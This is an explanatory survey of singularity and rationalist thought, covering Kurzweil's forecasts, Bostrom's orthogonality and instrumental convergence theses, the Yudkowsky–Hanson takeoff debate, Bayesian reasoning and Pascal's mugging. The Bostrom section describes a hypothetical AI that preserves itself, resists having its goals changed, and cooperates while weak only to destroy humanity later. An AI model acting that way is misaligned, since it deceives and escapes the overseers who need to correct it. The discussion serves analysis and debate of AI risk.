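Kurzweil bases his forecast on the history of computing. *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (Kurzweil, 2001) plots 49 twentieth-century calculators and computers by how many instructions per second a thousand dollars would buy. The points curve upward on a logarithmic scale, where steady exponential growth would make a straight line. Computing power per dollar doubled every three years from 1910 to 1950 and every two years from 1950 to 1966, and by 2001 it was doubling every year.

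Kurzweil explains this with what he calls the law of accelerating returns. Each generation of technology supplies better tools for making the next, so progress speeds up. Progress with any single method follows an S-shaped curve, starting slowly, climbing, and flattening as the method reaches its limits. Engineers then switch to another method and the climb resumes. He counts the integrated circuit as the fifth such method in computing, after electromechanical calculators, relays, vacuum tubes and single transistors. He expected Moore's law to end by 2019 and three-dimensional chips to take over.

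Let *V* be the computing power that a dollar buys and *W* the world's knowledge of how to build computers. Kurzweil assumes that *V* is proportional to *W* and that *W* grows at a rate proportional to *V*, so *W* grows at a rate proportional to itself, which is the *k* = 1 case above. He then adds that spending on computers also grows exponentially. This makes the percentage growth rate rise every year, and the result is a double exponential. It is steeper than compound interest, but he writes that growth rates "remain finite, albeit extraordinarily large". Only people whose own minds had not sped up would see a break in history.

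To turn the curve into dates, Kurzweil estimated the brain's computing capacity. He multiplied 100 billion neurons by 1,000 connections each and 200 calculations a second per connection, which gives 2 × 10^16 calculations a second. He projected that $1,000 would buy that much computing around 2023, and as much as all human brains combined around 2049. Because the curve is so steep, he argued, even a large error in the estimate would move the dates by only a few years. He accepted that hardware alone does not make a mind, and expected engineers to get the software by scanning and copying the brain. Billions of robots the size of blood cells would eventually do the scanning from inside the brain's capillaries.

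Kurzweil's two best-known dates are 2029 and 2045. *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025) quotes him as saying that by 2029 AI will be able to "do everything that any human being can do", and that by 2045 people will have multiplied their intelligence a billionfold by merging with it. The summary of his latest book puts the increase at a millionfold. The two figures differ by a factor of a thousand, so they are not measurements, and he seems to use them to mean "beyond imagining".

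Kurzweil is optimistic because he expects humans to merge with machines. He thinks most intelligence will be nonbiological but will descend from ours, and "our civilization will remain human". He expects the new minds to look like "transcendent servants" to people who choose not to change, and to need only a trivial part of their power to look after those people. He bases this on the machines' human origin, which is much weaker support than he offers for his projections of hardware progress.

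Kurzweil does not fit neatly into Yudkowsky's first school. Kurzweil's essay also borrows Good's idea, describing a thousand scientists, each a thousand times more intelligent than today's, who use their intelligence to become more intelligent still. He borrows from Vinge too, calling the Singularity "a rupture in the fabric of human history", but thinks that we can say meaningful things about life after it.

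The historian Michael Bess, in *Ray Kurzweil and the Singularity*, objects that exponential growth cannot last in practice. He takes Kurzweil to mean that progress doubles in fourteen years, then in seven, and so on, and he thinks this soon becomes absurd. If the intervals really kept halving, infinitely many doublings would fit into 28 years, as in the *k* = 2 case, but Kurzweil's formulas give slower growth than that. On limits, Kurzweil replies that rabbits that reach Australia run out of food, but engineers can change methods, and matter and energy will not run short for a couple of centuries. Engineers did change methods several times in the twentieth century. Kurzweil is extrapolating when he assumes they will always find another in time, and calling this a "law" makes it sound more certain than it is.

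### Bostrom's two theses

In Kurzweil's account, the new minds are partly human, so the question of what they will want hardly comes up. Bostrom made that question central to the subject. *The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012) defends two claims that most later arguments about dangerous AI depend on in some form.

Bostrom's orthogonality thesis is that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal. He uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and working out how to achieve goals. A brilliant machine's only goal could therefore be to count the grains of sand on the Philippine island of Boracay, or to make as many paperclips as possible. He thinks such a machine would be easier to build than one with human values.

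Bostrom had made this point to Yudkowsky in 1998, and the paper answers the younger Yudkowsky's hope that a superior mind would discover what is right and do it. Bostrom grants, for the sake of argument, that moral facts exist and that any fully rational being would act on them. Even so, a machine might plan superbly but lack whatever faculty it would need to grasp those facts. It would not be fully rational in the philosophical sense, but it would be no less powerful.

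The second claim, the instrumental convergence thesis, is that very different final goals call for many of the same intermediate steps. A machine whose only goal is to calculate digits of pi will calculate more of them if it continues to exist, if nobody changes its goal, and if it has sharper reasoning, better technology, and more matter and energy. So it has reasons to pursue all of these, but only as means to that goal. Even a modest goal may be unsafe. A machine told to make 32 paperclips could use spare resources to keep rechecking the count, as long as this didn't require giving up anything it valued.

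To a machine whose goal is to calculate digits of pi, people are possible threats, and Bostrom adds in a footnote that "they certainly constitute physical resources". The machine might cooperate with people for years because that served its goal. It would stop as soon as it expected to get more digits by destroying humanity than by working with it. A machine's good conduct while it is weak is therefore poor evidence of how it will behave later.

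Bostrom qualifies his argument in several ways that popular versions tend to omit. The orthogonality thesis concerns which minds are possible, and designers might deliberately build one that values human welfare. A superintelligence with equally powerful rivals might have reasons for restraint that nobody yet understands well. An agent may also want to change its own goals, for example to make its promises believable. Stuart Armstrong, a colleague of Bostrom's at Oxford, later defended a narrower version of the orthogonality thesis in *General Purpose Intelligence*, arguing that superintelligent agents with essentially arbitrary goals can exist.

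If true, both theses remove a guarantee of safety that many people had taken for granted, but they do not show that disaster is likely. To get from "a superintelligence could want anything" to "it will probably want something terrible", one needs a further premise about how companies build these systems and how well they can choose the goals. Someone who thinks that training on human writing makes humane goals much more common than paperclip goals can accept everything in Bostrom's paper and remain fairly calm.

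In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom added a model of how fast a system's intelligence would grow. *Modeling intelligence as a project-specific factor of production*, a later post, presents a simplified form of the model and extends it. Intelligence grows at a rate equal to the effort and skill that go into improving the system, divided by its "recalcitrance", or resistance to improvement. If the system supplies all the effort itself and resistance stays constant, growth is exponential, as in Kurzweil's curve. If resistance falls as intelligence rises, growth can be explosive, as in Good's intelligence explosion. If resistance rises fast enough, progress slows down.

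### Yudkowsky's narrow target

Yudkowsky rejects most of Kurzweil's forecast but agrees that something enormous is coming. He told Horgan that AI is a software problem, so Moore's law can't predict when it will arrive, and that smarter-than-human AI "breaks your graphs". He thought merging with machines was an unlikely route to the first superhuman minds. He compared it to fitting a horse with a robotic exoskeleton, which nobody could begin to do until a century after the first cars, and which would still leave the horse slower than a real car. He also doubted that the first strong AI would come from neuroscience, just as the first aeroplanes did not look like birds. On this last point he has done better than Kurzweil, since today's systems borrow only loosely from the brain and did not depend on the capillary robots Kurzweil predicted.

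He added that outcomes "are not good by default". In his view they can be made good, but only through hard work that the people in charge may have no immediate reason to do. He had concluded long before that few possible outcomes are good. Bostrom's second claim explains why failing to reach one would be fatal, because most inhumane goals would lead a machine to take what people need to live. If the machine also improves itself quickly, its makers may not get a second attempt.

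How fast AI advances and whether it ends in disaster are separate questions, although people often confuse them. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) wrote that a very fast takeoff "is not necessarily a bad thing, nor inevitably a good one", because the outcome depends on the machine's goals. Slow progress could also end badly if the makers never learned to control what they were building. Fast progress increases the danger by removing the time to notice and correct mistakes.

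In the same report, Yudkowsky explained the question of speed using the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team started up in Chicago in December 1942. The reaction depended on the average number of new neutrons that each neutron produced. Below one, the reaction dies away. Fermi's reactor reached 1.0006, and its output doubled every two minutes until he shut it down 28 minutes later. He could control it only because a small share of the neutrons came out late. If the prompt neutrons, which are released immediately, had reached 1.0006 on their own, the output would have doubled every tenth of a second. Fermi understood the physics well enough to know this in advance, and Yudkowsky worries that nobody understands minds that well.

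Yudkowsky described three possibilities for AI. In a "fizzle", each gain makes the next so much harder that self-improvement soon stops. In a "combustion", AI gradually raises the growth rate of the whole economy. In an "explosion", one system improves itself so quickly that it leaves the rest of the world behind. Yudkowsky expected an explosion. He attributed the combustion view roughly to Robin Hanson, but noted that Hanson had not confirmed the description.

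### Hanson's objection

As early as 1998, a decade before he debated Yudkowsky on Overcoming Bias in late 2008, Hanson argued that people who improve anything do the easiest things first. For decades, computers had made engineers much more capable, yet Moore's law had not accelerated, because chips had become harder to design as the engineers got better. A mind that improved itself might run into the same problem.

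Hanson also thought that growth came from whole economies. Scott Alexander, who followed the debate as a new reader of the blog, writes in *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* that in Hanson's view, many people invent and improve many things over decades, and each invention becomes a starting point for others, as gears led to steam engines and steam engines to railways. On this view, no single project would get far enough ahead to take over the world. Hanson still expected much faster growth, and had predicted that an economy run by software copies of human brains might double in size in anywhere from a month to a year, while the present one takes many years.

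Yudkowsky replied that all past growth came from brains that stayed the same. In *Hard Takeoff*, one of his posts from the debate, he compared that growth to spending the interest on a bond, and self-improvement to reinvesting it. He argued that once the improver can improve itself, progress should either stall or accelerate explosively ("FOOM"). He thought a smooth rise at a pace comfortable for humans was unlikely because it would need exactly the right rate of diminishing returns.

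One reader asked how Yudkowsky could call the middle course unlikely after admitting that nobody could do the mathematics. Yudkowsky answered that you can know an asteroid has to pass through a small gap to hit the earth without being able to compute its path. The analogy holds only if the range of possible speeds is wide and human-friendly speeds make up a small part of it. Another reader denied this, saying that the growth rate could take any value and that no line separates fast from slow. In the comments on *Sustained Strong Recursion*, another post in the series, someone who appears to be Hanson called it "an open question" which AIs would gain the extra power of growth that Yudkowsky had in mind.

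Recent models based on the economics of innovation make this dispute more exact. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* explains that the exponent *k* in these models equals 1 + λ − β. The term λ, which is at most 1, measures how much additional researchers contribute when they work in parallel and partly duplicate one another's work. The term β measures how quickly good ideas become harder to find. Growth is explosive when λ is greater than β, and Hanson's argument about easy improvements amounts to saying that β is large. The models hold computing power fixed and measure how efficiently software uses it, so even a reliable value for *k* would not show how intelligent the machines become.

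Hanson and Yudkowsky debated again in person at the trading firm Jane Street Capital in June 2011, and Hanson returned to the subject in 2014. Both now look slightly wrong. AI has come from several competing companies with huge budgets, which is closer to what Hanson expected than to one program rewriting itself. But it did not come from copied brains, and AI now helps write the code for its successors, which is the feedback loop Yudkowsky cared about. Yudkowsky has since conceded that AI became general faster and earlier than he had argued to Hanson. He still predicts an explosion once machines are well above the level of John von Neumann, one of the most gifted mathematicians of the twentieth century, but he is less sure what happens below it, so progress up to the human level cannot settle their disagreement about what comes after.

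### Summits, an institute and a bestseller

In 2006 Kurzweil, Yudkowsky and Peter Thiel, the investor who had co-founded PayPal, started the Singularity Summit at Stanford University. The institute then held it every year until 2012, in San Francisco, San Jose or New York. Kurzweil is listed as a speaker at all seven summits, Yudkowsky at five and Bostrom only at the first. That first programme also included Max More and Bill McKibben, an environmentalist who had written against altering human beings. Later speakers included Vinge, Hanson and Daniel Kahneman.

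The summits brought together people who disagreed, and they let Yudkowsky's small institute use Kurzweil's famous name. They did little to bring Kurzweil's ideas into Yudkowsky's work. In his 2007 essay on the three schools, published after the first summit, Yudkowsky politely distinguishes his views from those of Kurzweil, his co-host. Most of what the two men have in common comes from Good and Vinge, whom both drew on.

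Bostrom built institutions, including the World Transhumanist Association, which he founded with the British philosopher David Pearce. At Oxford, his Future of Humanity Institute studied risks to human survival, a subject he thought supremely important because of the number of future lives at stake. Its researchers included Ord and Anders Sandberg, a Swedish transhumanist from the old mailing lists, and it shared an office with the Centre for Effective Altruism. In 2018 Open Philanthropy, a foundation close to the effective altruism movement, recommended a grant of up to about £13.4 million. The university closed the institute on 16 April 2024, a little over a year after a racist email that Bostrom had written in 1996 came to light. The institute attributed the closure to "increasing administrative headwinds" in the Faculty of Philosophy.

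Bostrom and Yudkowsky influenced each other. Bostrom saw the problem of machine morality first, but his 2012 paper *The Superintelligent Will* draws on Yudkowsky's work. It borrows Yudkowsky's example of old magazine covers on which a bug-eyed monster carries off a woman in a torn dress, as though an alien insect would find her attractive. It also cites him on the problem of giving a machine the right values, and thanks Luke Muehlhauser, then the head of Yudkowsky's institute, for comments. Bostrom credits the idea that most goals lead to the same intermediate steps to the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro, who had published two papers on it in 2008.

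*Superintelligence* became a bestseller and brought these arguments to people who would never have read a blog about them. In August 2014 Elon Musk recommended it on Twitter and warned that AI might be more dangerous than nuclear weapons, and Bill Gates also urged people to read it. Many AI researchers were unimpressed. Andrew Ng, who then ran research at the Chinese company Baidu, said in 2015 that worrying about evil machines was like worrying about overpopulation on Mars. The book's success helps explain why people often credit Bostrom with ideas he had developed alongside Yudkowsky, Omohundro and others.

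### What they say now

Kurzweil's forecasts have hardly changed. In 2024 he told Science Friday, an American radio programme, that by 2029, and probably sooner, AI would pass the Turing test, in which a machine has to pass for human in conversation. He also said he was "sticking with" 2045 for the Singularity. In a podcast interview excerpted in TeamDay's *Ray Kurzweil 2029 AGI Prediction*, he gives 2029 for artificial general intelligence, or AI that can match people across the full range of intellectual tasks. That forecast once made him look reckless, but he now has to explain why he has not moved it earlier, as Musk and others have.

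Bostrom's position has become harder to classify. In *Deep Utopia* (2024), he asks what people would live for if AI went well and solved all their practical problems. In a 2026 working paper on the best time to build superintelligence, he considers only the interests of living people. He compares building it to risky surgery for a fatal illness, since these people will otherwise die of old age and disease. He finds that even a high chance of catastrophe can be worth accepting. Under many of his assumptions, the best course is to reach the capability quickly and then pause briefly before using it fully. Someone who gave weight to future generations could reach a different answer with the same model.

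Yudkowsky, by contrast, has become more pessimistic. He used to say that hard work could make the outcome good, but in their 2025 book he and Nate Soares argue that nobody has time to do that work while the AI race continues. They write that companies grow their systems by training them on enormous amounts of data and cannot choose what goals the systems end up with. They call for an international halt.

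In 2001, Kurzweil was arguing with Bill Joy, a co-founder of Sun Microsystems who had proposed that humanity give up its most dangerous lines of research, including some in robotics and nanotechnology. Kurzweil defended Joy against experts who thought such machines were a century away, but rejected his proposal.

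## What rationalists hold about reasoning and value

Members who explain the rationalist community usually start with a way of thinking, though its forecasts about AI are its best-known beliefs. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in a welcome to new subscribers that he updated in 2026, describes a rationalist as someone who values that way of thinking highly and works at it. By his definition, a person could reject every forecast in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* and still be a rationalist. He counts himself a rationalist but not an effective altruist.

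### Accurate beliefs and good decisions

Yudkowsky gave the usual definitions in March 2009, in *What Do We Mean By “Rationality”?*. Epistemic rationality is "systematically improving the accuracy of your beliefs", and instrumental rationality is "systematically achieving your values". He compares beliefs to a map. If your map shows a bookcase where there isn't one, you will be disappointed when you go to get a book. He sometimes calls instrumental rationality "winning", which can mean getting anything a person cares about, including the good of others.

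Rationalists judge beliefs by probability theory and choices by decision theory. In one experiment, someone judged that a man called Bill was more likely to be an accountant who plays jazz than to play jazz at all. This cannot be right, because every accountant who plays jazz also plays jazz. The general rule is P(A) ≥ P(A and B), so psychologists can call the answer a mistake, however well it fits people's picture of Bill.

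Nobody can follow these rules in full, because on most real problems the calculations are far too large. Yudkowsky says this is why Less Wrong is a whole site rather than a page of axioms. Much of the Sequences is therefore about ordinary human weaknesses, such as deceiving yourself or flinching from bad news. The rules of probability apply to hunches and feelings as much as to spoken arguments, so Yudkowsky does not ask readers to imitate Mr. Spock.

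### One calculation

Rationalists treat a belief as a degree of confidence and write it as a probability. On this Bayesian view, a probability describes what a person knows, so someone can sensibly give nuclear war a 10% chance this century even though the century will happen only once. The rival frequentist view defines probability by how often something happens over many trials, so it doesn't apply to a single century. Other people can still check a Bayesian forecaster's record by seeing whether about 70% of the things she calls 70% likely happen.

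Yudkowsky's beginner's guide to Bayes' theorem, abridged as *An Intuitive Explanation of Bayes’s Theorem*, opens with a medical problem. Among forty-year-old women who go for routine screening, 1% have breast cancer. Mammograms are positive for 80% of those with cancer and 9.6% of those without it. The reader has to work out how likely a woman with a positive result is to have cancer.

Imagine 10,000 such women. A hundred have cancer, and 80 of those get a positive result. The other 9,900 do not have cancer, but about 950 of them get a positive result anyway. That makes 1,030 positive results, of which 80 are correct, so the woman's chance of having cancer is 80 in 1,030, or 7.8%. With percentages, and with a vertical bar for "given", the same sum is

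P(cancer | positive) = (0.8 × 0.01) ÷ (0.8 × 0.01 + 0.096 × 0.99) ≈ 0.078.

Most doctors who try the problem answer 70% to 80%, and only about 15% of them get it right. They focus on how accurate the test is and forget how rare the disease is. The starting figure of 1% is the *prior*, and the theorem determines how far the test result should move it. If the woman takes a second, equally accurate test whose errors are independent of the first's, and it is also positive, her chance of cancer rises to about 41%.

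### The duty to change your mind

A Bayesian also has to decide in advance what would count against a belief. Yudkowsky explains why in *Conservation of Expected Evidence*, using the witch trials that the priest Friedrich Spee described in 1631. The courts took a bad life as proof of the accused woman's guilt, but they took a good life as proof too, because witches supposedly pretended to be virtuous. They also treated both fear and calm in prison as signs of guilt.

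Yudkowsky objects that this breaks a law of probability as well as being unfair. Let H be a hypothesis and E a piece of evidence that may or may not turn up. Then

P(H) = P(H | E) × P(E) + P(H | not E) × P(not E).

Your belief before a test must equal the average of the beliefs you might hold after it, weighted by how likely each result is. In the mammogram example, a positive result has a 10.3% chance and would raise the estimate from 1% to 7.8%. A negative result has an 89.7% chance and would lower it to 0.22%. The weighted average is still 1%, because the larger change is much less likely. Nobody can therefore plan a test that will, on average, confirm what they already think.

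Yudkowsky applies the rule to religion, arguing that someone who says God hides to test our faith has to count the miracles in the Bible as evidence against God. The rule applies equally to his own forecasts. Anyone who takes rapid progress in AI as a sign of approaching disaster has to take slow progress as a sign of safety, and anyone who treats both as bad news is making the same mistake as the judges.

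### What became of the psychology

The Sequences appeared at a hopeful time for research on human error. Psychologists were reporting that tiny cues could steer people's behavior, for example that reading words connected with old age made them walk more slowly. It seemed possible to escape such influences by learning about them. Soon after Yudkowsky finished the essays in April 2009, researchers began to repeat many of psychology's famous experiments and could not get the same results. Some of the original findings came from searching data until a publishable pattern turned up, and a few were fraudulent.

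This weakens some parts of the Sequences far more than others. The mathematics does not rest on experiments. The classic findings about probability errors have held up much better than the walking-speed studies, and researchers have replicated the result about doctors many times. But these errors depend heavily on how the question is worded. As many as 46% of doctors solve the mammogram problem when it is stated in numbers of women instead of percentages. People who do that well after a change of wording have a usable sense of probability, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that human reason is simply defective.

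The promise that learning about biases would make people much more successful has held up worst. Scott Alexander pointed out as early as 2009 that this had not happened. By 2014, CFAR workshop alumni were saying that the main benefit was the company of other alumni. The habits that have lasted are modest, such as writing down the evidence for and against a worrying thought. Many rationalist and effective altruist organizations also give job candidates a sample task and grade it without knowing who did it.

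### "Shut up and multiply"

Members choose between actions by comparing their expected values. To calculate an action's expected value, you multiply the worth of each possible outcome by its probability and add up the results. Suppose someone offers you $10 if two coins both land heads, and you pay $1 if they don't. You will probably lose, but the bet's expected value is 0.25 × $10 − 0.75 × $1 = $1.75, so by this rule you should take it.

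Suppose a rescue team can either save 100 people for certain or take a 60% chance of saving 200. Many people prefer the certainty, but the gamble saves 120 people on average. Yudkowsky's slogan "shut up and multiply", from his 2008 essays, implies that the team should take the gamble. He reasons that each person's life matters as much as the next, so a rescuer should not give up twenty lives, on average, for the comfort of certainty.

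He applied the slogan even to extreme cases. In his best-known example, you must choose between torturing one person for fifty years and giving each of an inconceivably large number of people a speck of dust in the eye. He chose the torture, reasoning that enough tiny harms must outweigh a huge one. The choice divided his readers. *Is Morality a Valid Preference?*, a post on Less Wrong, describes the site's prevailing ethics as a form of utilitarianism, the view that the right act produces the best total result, and then chooses the specks.

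Paul Gowder, who argued with Yudkowsky about the case, objected that multiplying also rests on an intuition, and that Yudkowsky had not argued for it. In *The "Intuitions" Behind "Utilitarianism"*, Yudkowsky accepts that moral arguments start from intuitions and says the task is to use some of them to correct others. A commenter on the LessWrong version of the essay found this less impressive than it sounds. In the commenter's reading, Yudkowsky likes both helping people in ways that feel good and mathematical proportion, and uses the slogan to say that he likes proportion more.

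Many philosophers share John Rawls's complaint that utilitarians ignore the separateness of persons. Each victim gets one dust speck, and nobody suffers the sum. Defenders of utilitarianism answer that governments already weigh small burdens on many people against disaster for a few. A 20-mile-an-hour speed limit on every road would save lives, but most voters would reject it because it would waste their time.

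Under expected utility theory, a consistent person maximizes the average of some measure of value, but the theory does not require that measure to double whenever the number of lives doubles. That is a further moral premise, and the argument about humanity's distant future depends on something close to it.

### Astronomical waste

In *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom (2003) applied expected value to everyone who might ever live. Stars are burning now with nobody using their energy, so he asked how many potential lives humanity loses for each year it delays settling space.

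He considered only the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes ours, with about 10^13 stars. He assumed that advanced machinery around a star could perform 10^42 calculations a second and that a human brain performs about 10^17. Then the number of simulated people who could live there at once is

10^13 × 10^42 ÷ 10^17 = 10^38.

A century's delay therefore loses about 10^38 human lives, or 10^29 a second. For readers who doubt that a computer could house a person, he repeated the calculation with ten billion biological people around each star. The loss is then more than ten trillion (10^13) lives a second, over a thousand times the number of people alive today.

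Bostrom concluded from these figures that reducing the risk of humanity never settling space matters more than settling it sooner. By the same figures, settling it even one second sooner would do more good than any charity has ever done. But galaxies last for billions of years, while anything we do now might change the date of settlement by years or decades. If the future lasts a billion years, one percent of it is ten million years, so cutting the risk of extinction or other permanent ruin by one percentage point would justify a delay of ten million years.

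Suppose a new technology would bring space settlement forward by ten years but raise the risk of extinction by a tenth of a percentage point. The added risk would lose, on average, a million years of settlement. Bostrom reduced utilitarian duty to the maxim "Minimize existential risk!" Yudkowsky had urged everyone seven years earlier to reach the Singularity as fast as possible, but he too had recently stopped putting speed first.

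Bostrom assumes that future lives will be worth living, that a life counts for no less because many others exist, and that it counts for about as much in the distant future as now. He argues that his conclusion still holds under somewhat looser assumptions. But the conclusion does require that failing to create a happy person is a loss. Many philosophers deny this, on the grounds that nobody misses out. They hold a *person-affecting* view, on which an outcome can be bad only if it is bad for someone.

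In the same paper, Bostrom worked out what that view implies. Extinction would take roughly 40 years of life from each of the six billion people then alive, a disaster he compared to poverty and disease. And if new technology could give living people vastly longer lives, they would have a reason to want it quickly, before they died of old age.

He put numbers on this second reason many years later. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, assumes that people today have 40 years left on average, and that a friendly superintelligence could hold everybody's risk of death at that of a healthy twenty-year-old, which gives about 1,400 years. Let *x* be the chance that launching it kills everyone at once. Launching now rather than never lengthens the average life if

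(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40,

which holds for any *x* below about 97%. The same philosopher can thus tell us to wait ten million years for one point of safety, or to accept a 97% risk of death, depending on whose lives he counts.

The simple model leaves out much, including the option of waiting while safety research improves. When Bostrom posted *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* online, he warned that he had set aside the aim of minimizing existential risk, which anyone choosing the best course overall would need to consider. In *Full speed ahead*, the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström nonetheless reads the paper as mostly favouring a rush to superintelligence and calls that position "abhorrent" in present circumstances.

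### Pascal's mugging

Multiplying probabilities by stakes fails more embarrassingly when the stakes can grow without limit. Blaise Pascal argued in the seventeenth century that people should believe in God because even a small chance of eternal bliss outweighs anything they might give up on earth. A familiar reply is that there are many possible gods, including one who lets only atheists into heaven, and their promises cancel out. In *Pascal's Mugging* (2007), Yudkowsky described a version of Pascal's argument that is harder to dismiss.

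A stranger demands five dollars and says that if you refuse, he will use magic powers from outside our universe to create and kill 3↑↑↑↑3 people. In this notation for very large numbers, 3↑3 is 27, and 3↑↑3 is 3 to the power of 27, or 7,625,597,484,987. 3↑↑↑3 is a tower of exponents containing that many threes, and the stranger's number, with one more arrow, is far larger. He is almost certainly lying, but can you be sure that the tiny chance he is telling the truth, multiplied by all those lives, comes to less than five dollars?

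An absurd story is improbable, but the mugger can make the stakes outgrow that improbability by as much as he likes. A common formal version of Occam's razor halves a hypothesis's probability for every extra bit, or binary digit, needed to describe it, so twenty extra bits make it about a million times less likely. In *Pascal's Muggle* (2013), Yudkowsky worked out how long the description of the mugger's story would have to be to cancel the threat. If he threatens 10^100 lives, 332 bits are enough, and a full account of his home universe might well be that long. If he threatens 10 to the power of 10^100 lives, the description would have to be longer than anyone could store in all the atoms we can observe, yet he can name that number in a short phrase.

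Yudkowsky said in 2007 that he had no satisfactory answer to Pascal's mugging, and that he would sooner question his grasp of rationality than pay the mugger. The problem worried him mainly because a machine that simply followed the expected-utility formula would pay.

Hanson proposed what Yudkowsky calls a leverage penalty. Very few people can ever be in a position to decide the fate of *N* others, so you should divide your probability of being one of them by about *N*. The mugger then gains nothing by naming a larger number. But the penalty makes your starting probability so low that you could never see enough evidence to believe him, even if he tore open the sky and showed you the controls of the universe. A fault in your brain would always be a more likely explanation. You would also have to reject a well-tested theory of physics if it implied that our descendants could be numerous enough.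 Yudkowsky disliked this result, but he could find no better starting point than a leverage penalty combined with Occam's razor.

A simpler policy is to ignore probabilities below some threshold. *Probabilities Small Enough To Ignore* defends this policy but admits that the choice of threshold is a little arbitrary. The result also depends on how risks are grouped, since a million risks that are negligible individually can add up to a serious one. *What is so wrong with the dogmatic solution to recklessness?* recommends being completely certain that the mugger is lying or mistaken, but admits that this doesn't rule out less absurd long shots.

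Philosophers outside the community have taken up the puzzle too. In Russell's dialogue *Planning for Pascal's Mugging* (2022), a friend advises the victim to allow for mistakes in his own estimates of expected value, and the two discuss how far that would protect him. There may be no painless solution. Nick Beckstead and Teruji Thomas proved that any theory of risky choice must do at least one of three unattractive things: recommend giving up any sure good for a tiny chance of something enormous, pass up an arbitrarily large gain to avoid a slight increase in risk, or deny that if A is better than B, and B than C, then A is better than C.

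In *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again*, the mugger needs no magic to make his case. He asks for a pint in a pub, arguing from plausible facts about the long-term future that even buying him a drink has a minute chance of changing humanity's fate. His numbers are like those in *Astronomical Waste*, which are far smaller than 3↑↑↑↑3 but still large enough to support his argument.

### Whether the worry about AI is a mugging

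Critics often compare the fear of AI to Pascal's wager, but most people who hold that fear don't think the probability of disaster is tiny. For the essay *AI risk is not a Pascal's wager*, the writer asked people who work on AI safety how likely humanity is to go extinct in the next decade. They gave figures such as 10%, 20% or 50%, and sometimes 99%. The writer's own guess is about 1%, which is still an ordinary probability, roughly the chance that a person has red hair.

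Physicists had a similar exchange in 1939, when Enrico Fermi called a nuclear chain reaction a "remote possibility". Isidor Rabi asked what he meant by remote, and Fermi said ten per cent. Rabi answered that ten per cent is not remote if we may die of it.

With eight billion people alive, a 10% risk of extinction amounts to 800 million expected deaths, and a 1% risk to 80 million. Someone who cares only about people alive today would have enough reason to spend money on reducing either risk. Yudkowsky also argues this way. He says that he usually ignores a one-off chance of 0.1% when planning, and that he does not justify his work by multiplying a tiny probability by a huge payoff.

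The figures of 10% and up are opinions, and the essayist gives two reasons they probably run high. First, people who look into AI and expect extinction take jobs trying to prevent it, while people who expect AI to automate programming do something else. Second, a person who says 50% feels moderate among colleagues who say 99%. The survey shows that members are not relying on tiny probabilities, but it doesn't show whether they are right.

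A reader replied that the essay had misidentified the small probability at issue. When philosophers accuse longtermists of Pascal's reasoning, they mean the small chance that an immense future population will ever exist. If AI is likely to kill everyone this century, that chance is even smaller, and the objection is stronger. The reader is right about arguments that existential risk should almost automatically outrank every other cause. But a person can think a 10% chance of extinction deserves serious attention without relying on those arguments.

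A single donor or researcher still has only a tiny chance of preventing human extinction. *Pascal's mugging*, a reference entry on the subject, compares this to voting, where one ballot is very unlikely to decide an important election. If a project had a one-in-a-million chance of preventing extinction, it would save 8,000 lives on average.

That sum assumes that the project does more good than harm. In 2000 the same reasoning would have supported a donation to the Singularity Institute, which then planned to build a self-improving AI as soon as it could. Nick Szabo, the programmer who had written for *Extropy*, makes a related objection to what he calls "Pascal's scams". He thinks people usually estimate such low probabilities because they have poor information, so they have little idea what their effort will achieve. The simple calculation that a one-in-a-thousand chance of $1 billion is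 worth nearly $1 million of effort doesn't account for this. His objection is strongest against claims about which particular project will help, and weakest against someone who has good reasons for estimating 10%.

### Beliefs that often come with the method

Many members of the community are atheists, though nobody has to be. Yudkowsky treats God as a hypothesis like any other, and argues that a complete mind such as Thor's would take far more bits to describe than the equations that explain lightning.

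Many also think that thoughts and feelings are purely physical processes, a view called physicalism. Some infer that a computer running the right process would think and feel. The philosopher John Searle disagreed, pointing out that a computer simulation of a storm doesn't make anyone wet. Defenders reply that thinking may be more like arithmetic, since a computer that simulates adding two numbers really does add them.

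Cryonics appeals to some members because, if a mind consists of patterns in the brain, freezing the brain might preserve it. One Less Wrong reader estimated the chances of four things that all had to go right at 95%, 80%, 30% and 20%, and multiplied them to get a chance of revival of about 5%. Yudkowsky objected that the reader had listed only obstacles and left out other routes to success, such as another company taking over the frozen patients. Another reader, trained in biology, thought freezing would destroy some of the proteins that help store a mind.

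The least familiar of these beliefs concern decision theory. In Newcomb's problem, which Robert Nozick made famous in 1969, one box holds $1,000 and a second, closed box holds either $1 million or nothing. You may take both boxes or only the closed one. A very good predictor has already put $1 million in the closed box if she predicted that you would take only that box, and left it empty otherwise.

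Causal decision theorists take both boxes, because the money is either in the closed box or not, and nothing you do now can change that. But if the predictor is right 99% of the time, people who take both boxes get $11,000 on average, while people who take only the closed box get $990,000. Yudkowsky would rather have the million, and he and others in his circle developed theories on which you choose as though you were choosing the output of your decision process wherever it occurs, including in the predictor's model of you. Their opponents answer that the predictor has arranged to reward irrational people, and that a rational person can regret this without imitating them. Roko's basilisk, a notorious thought experiment about a future AI that punishes people who did not help to create it, draws on the same family of theories.

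### Argument or faith

Econlib (2017) quotes the economist Tyler Cowen telling the journalist Ezra Klein that the rationalist community is "just another kind of religion". Cowen said he saw nothing wrong with that and enjoyed the community's writers, but would approve of them more if they called themselves the irrationality community.

Members reply by pointing to their method. Yudkowsky writes in *What Do We Mean By “Rationality”?* that he follows probability theory because he expects it to make his beliefs more accurate, and would have reason to stop if it didn't. He does not treat it as "the holy word handed down from Laplace", the mathematician who developed it. He also suggests replacing the word "rational" with the nonsense word "foozal" to see whether an argument still persuades without the flattering label. He abandoned his own most important belief, that a superintelligence would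 be good, after years of defending it.

A philosopher can accept all this and still ask where the priors come from. Suppose two people agree that some new discovery about AI is about eight times more likely if disaster is coming than if it isn't. If one of them started at 1%, she should now be at about 8%. If the other started at 50%, he should be at about 89%. Both have followed Bayes' theorem, and they still disagree widely. In the medical example, hospitals can estimate the prior by counting how many women have cancer, but there are no past superintelligences to count. *An Intuitive Explanation of Bayes’s Theorem* answers the question with a joke ("Never ask that question"), then adds that priors are true or false like any other belief and that people can check them against reality.

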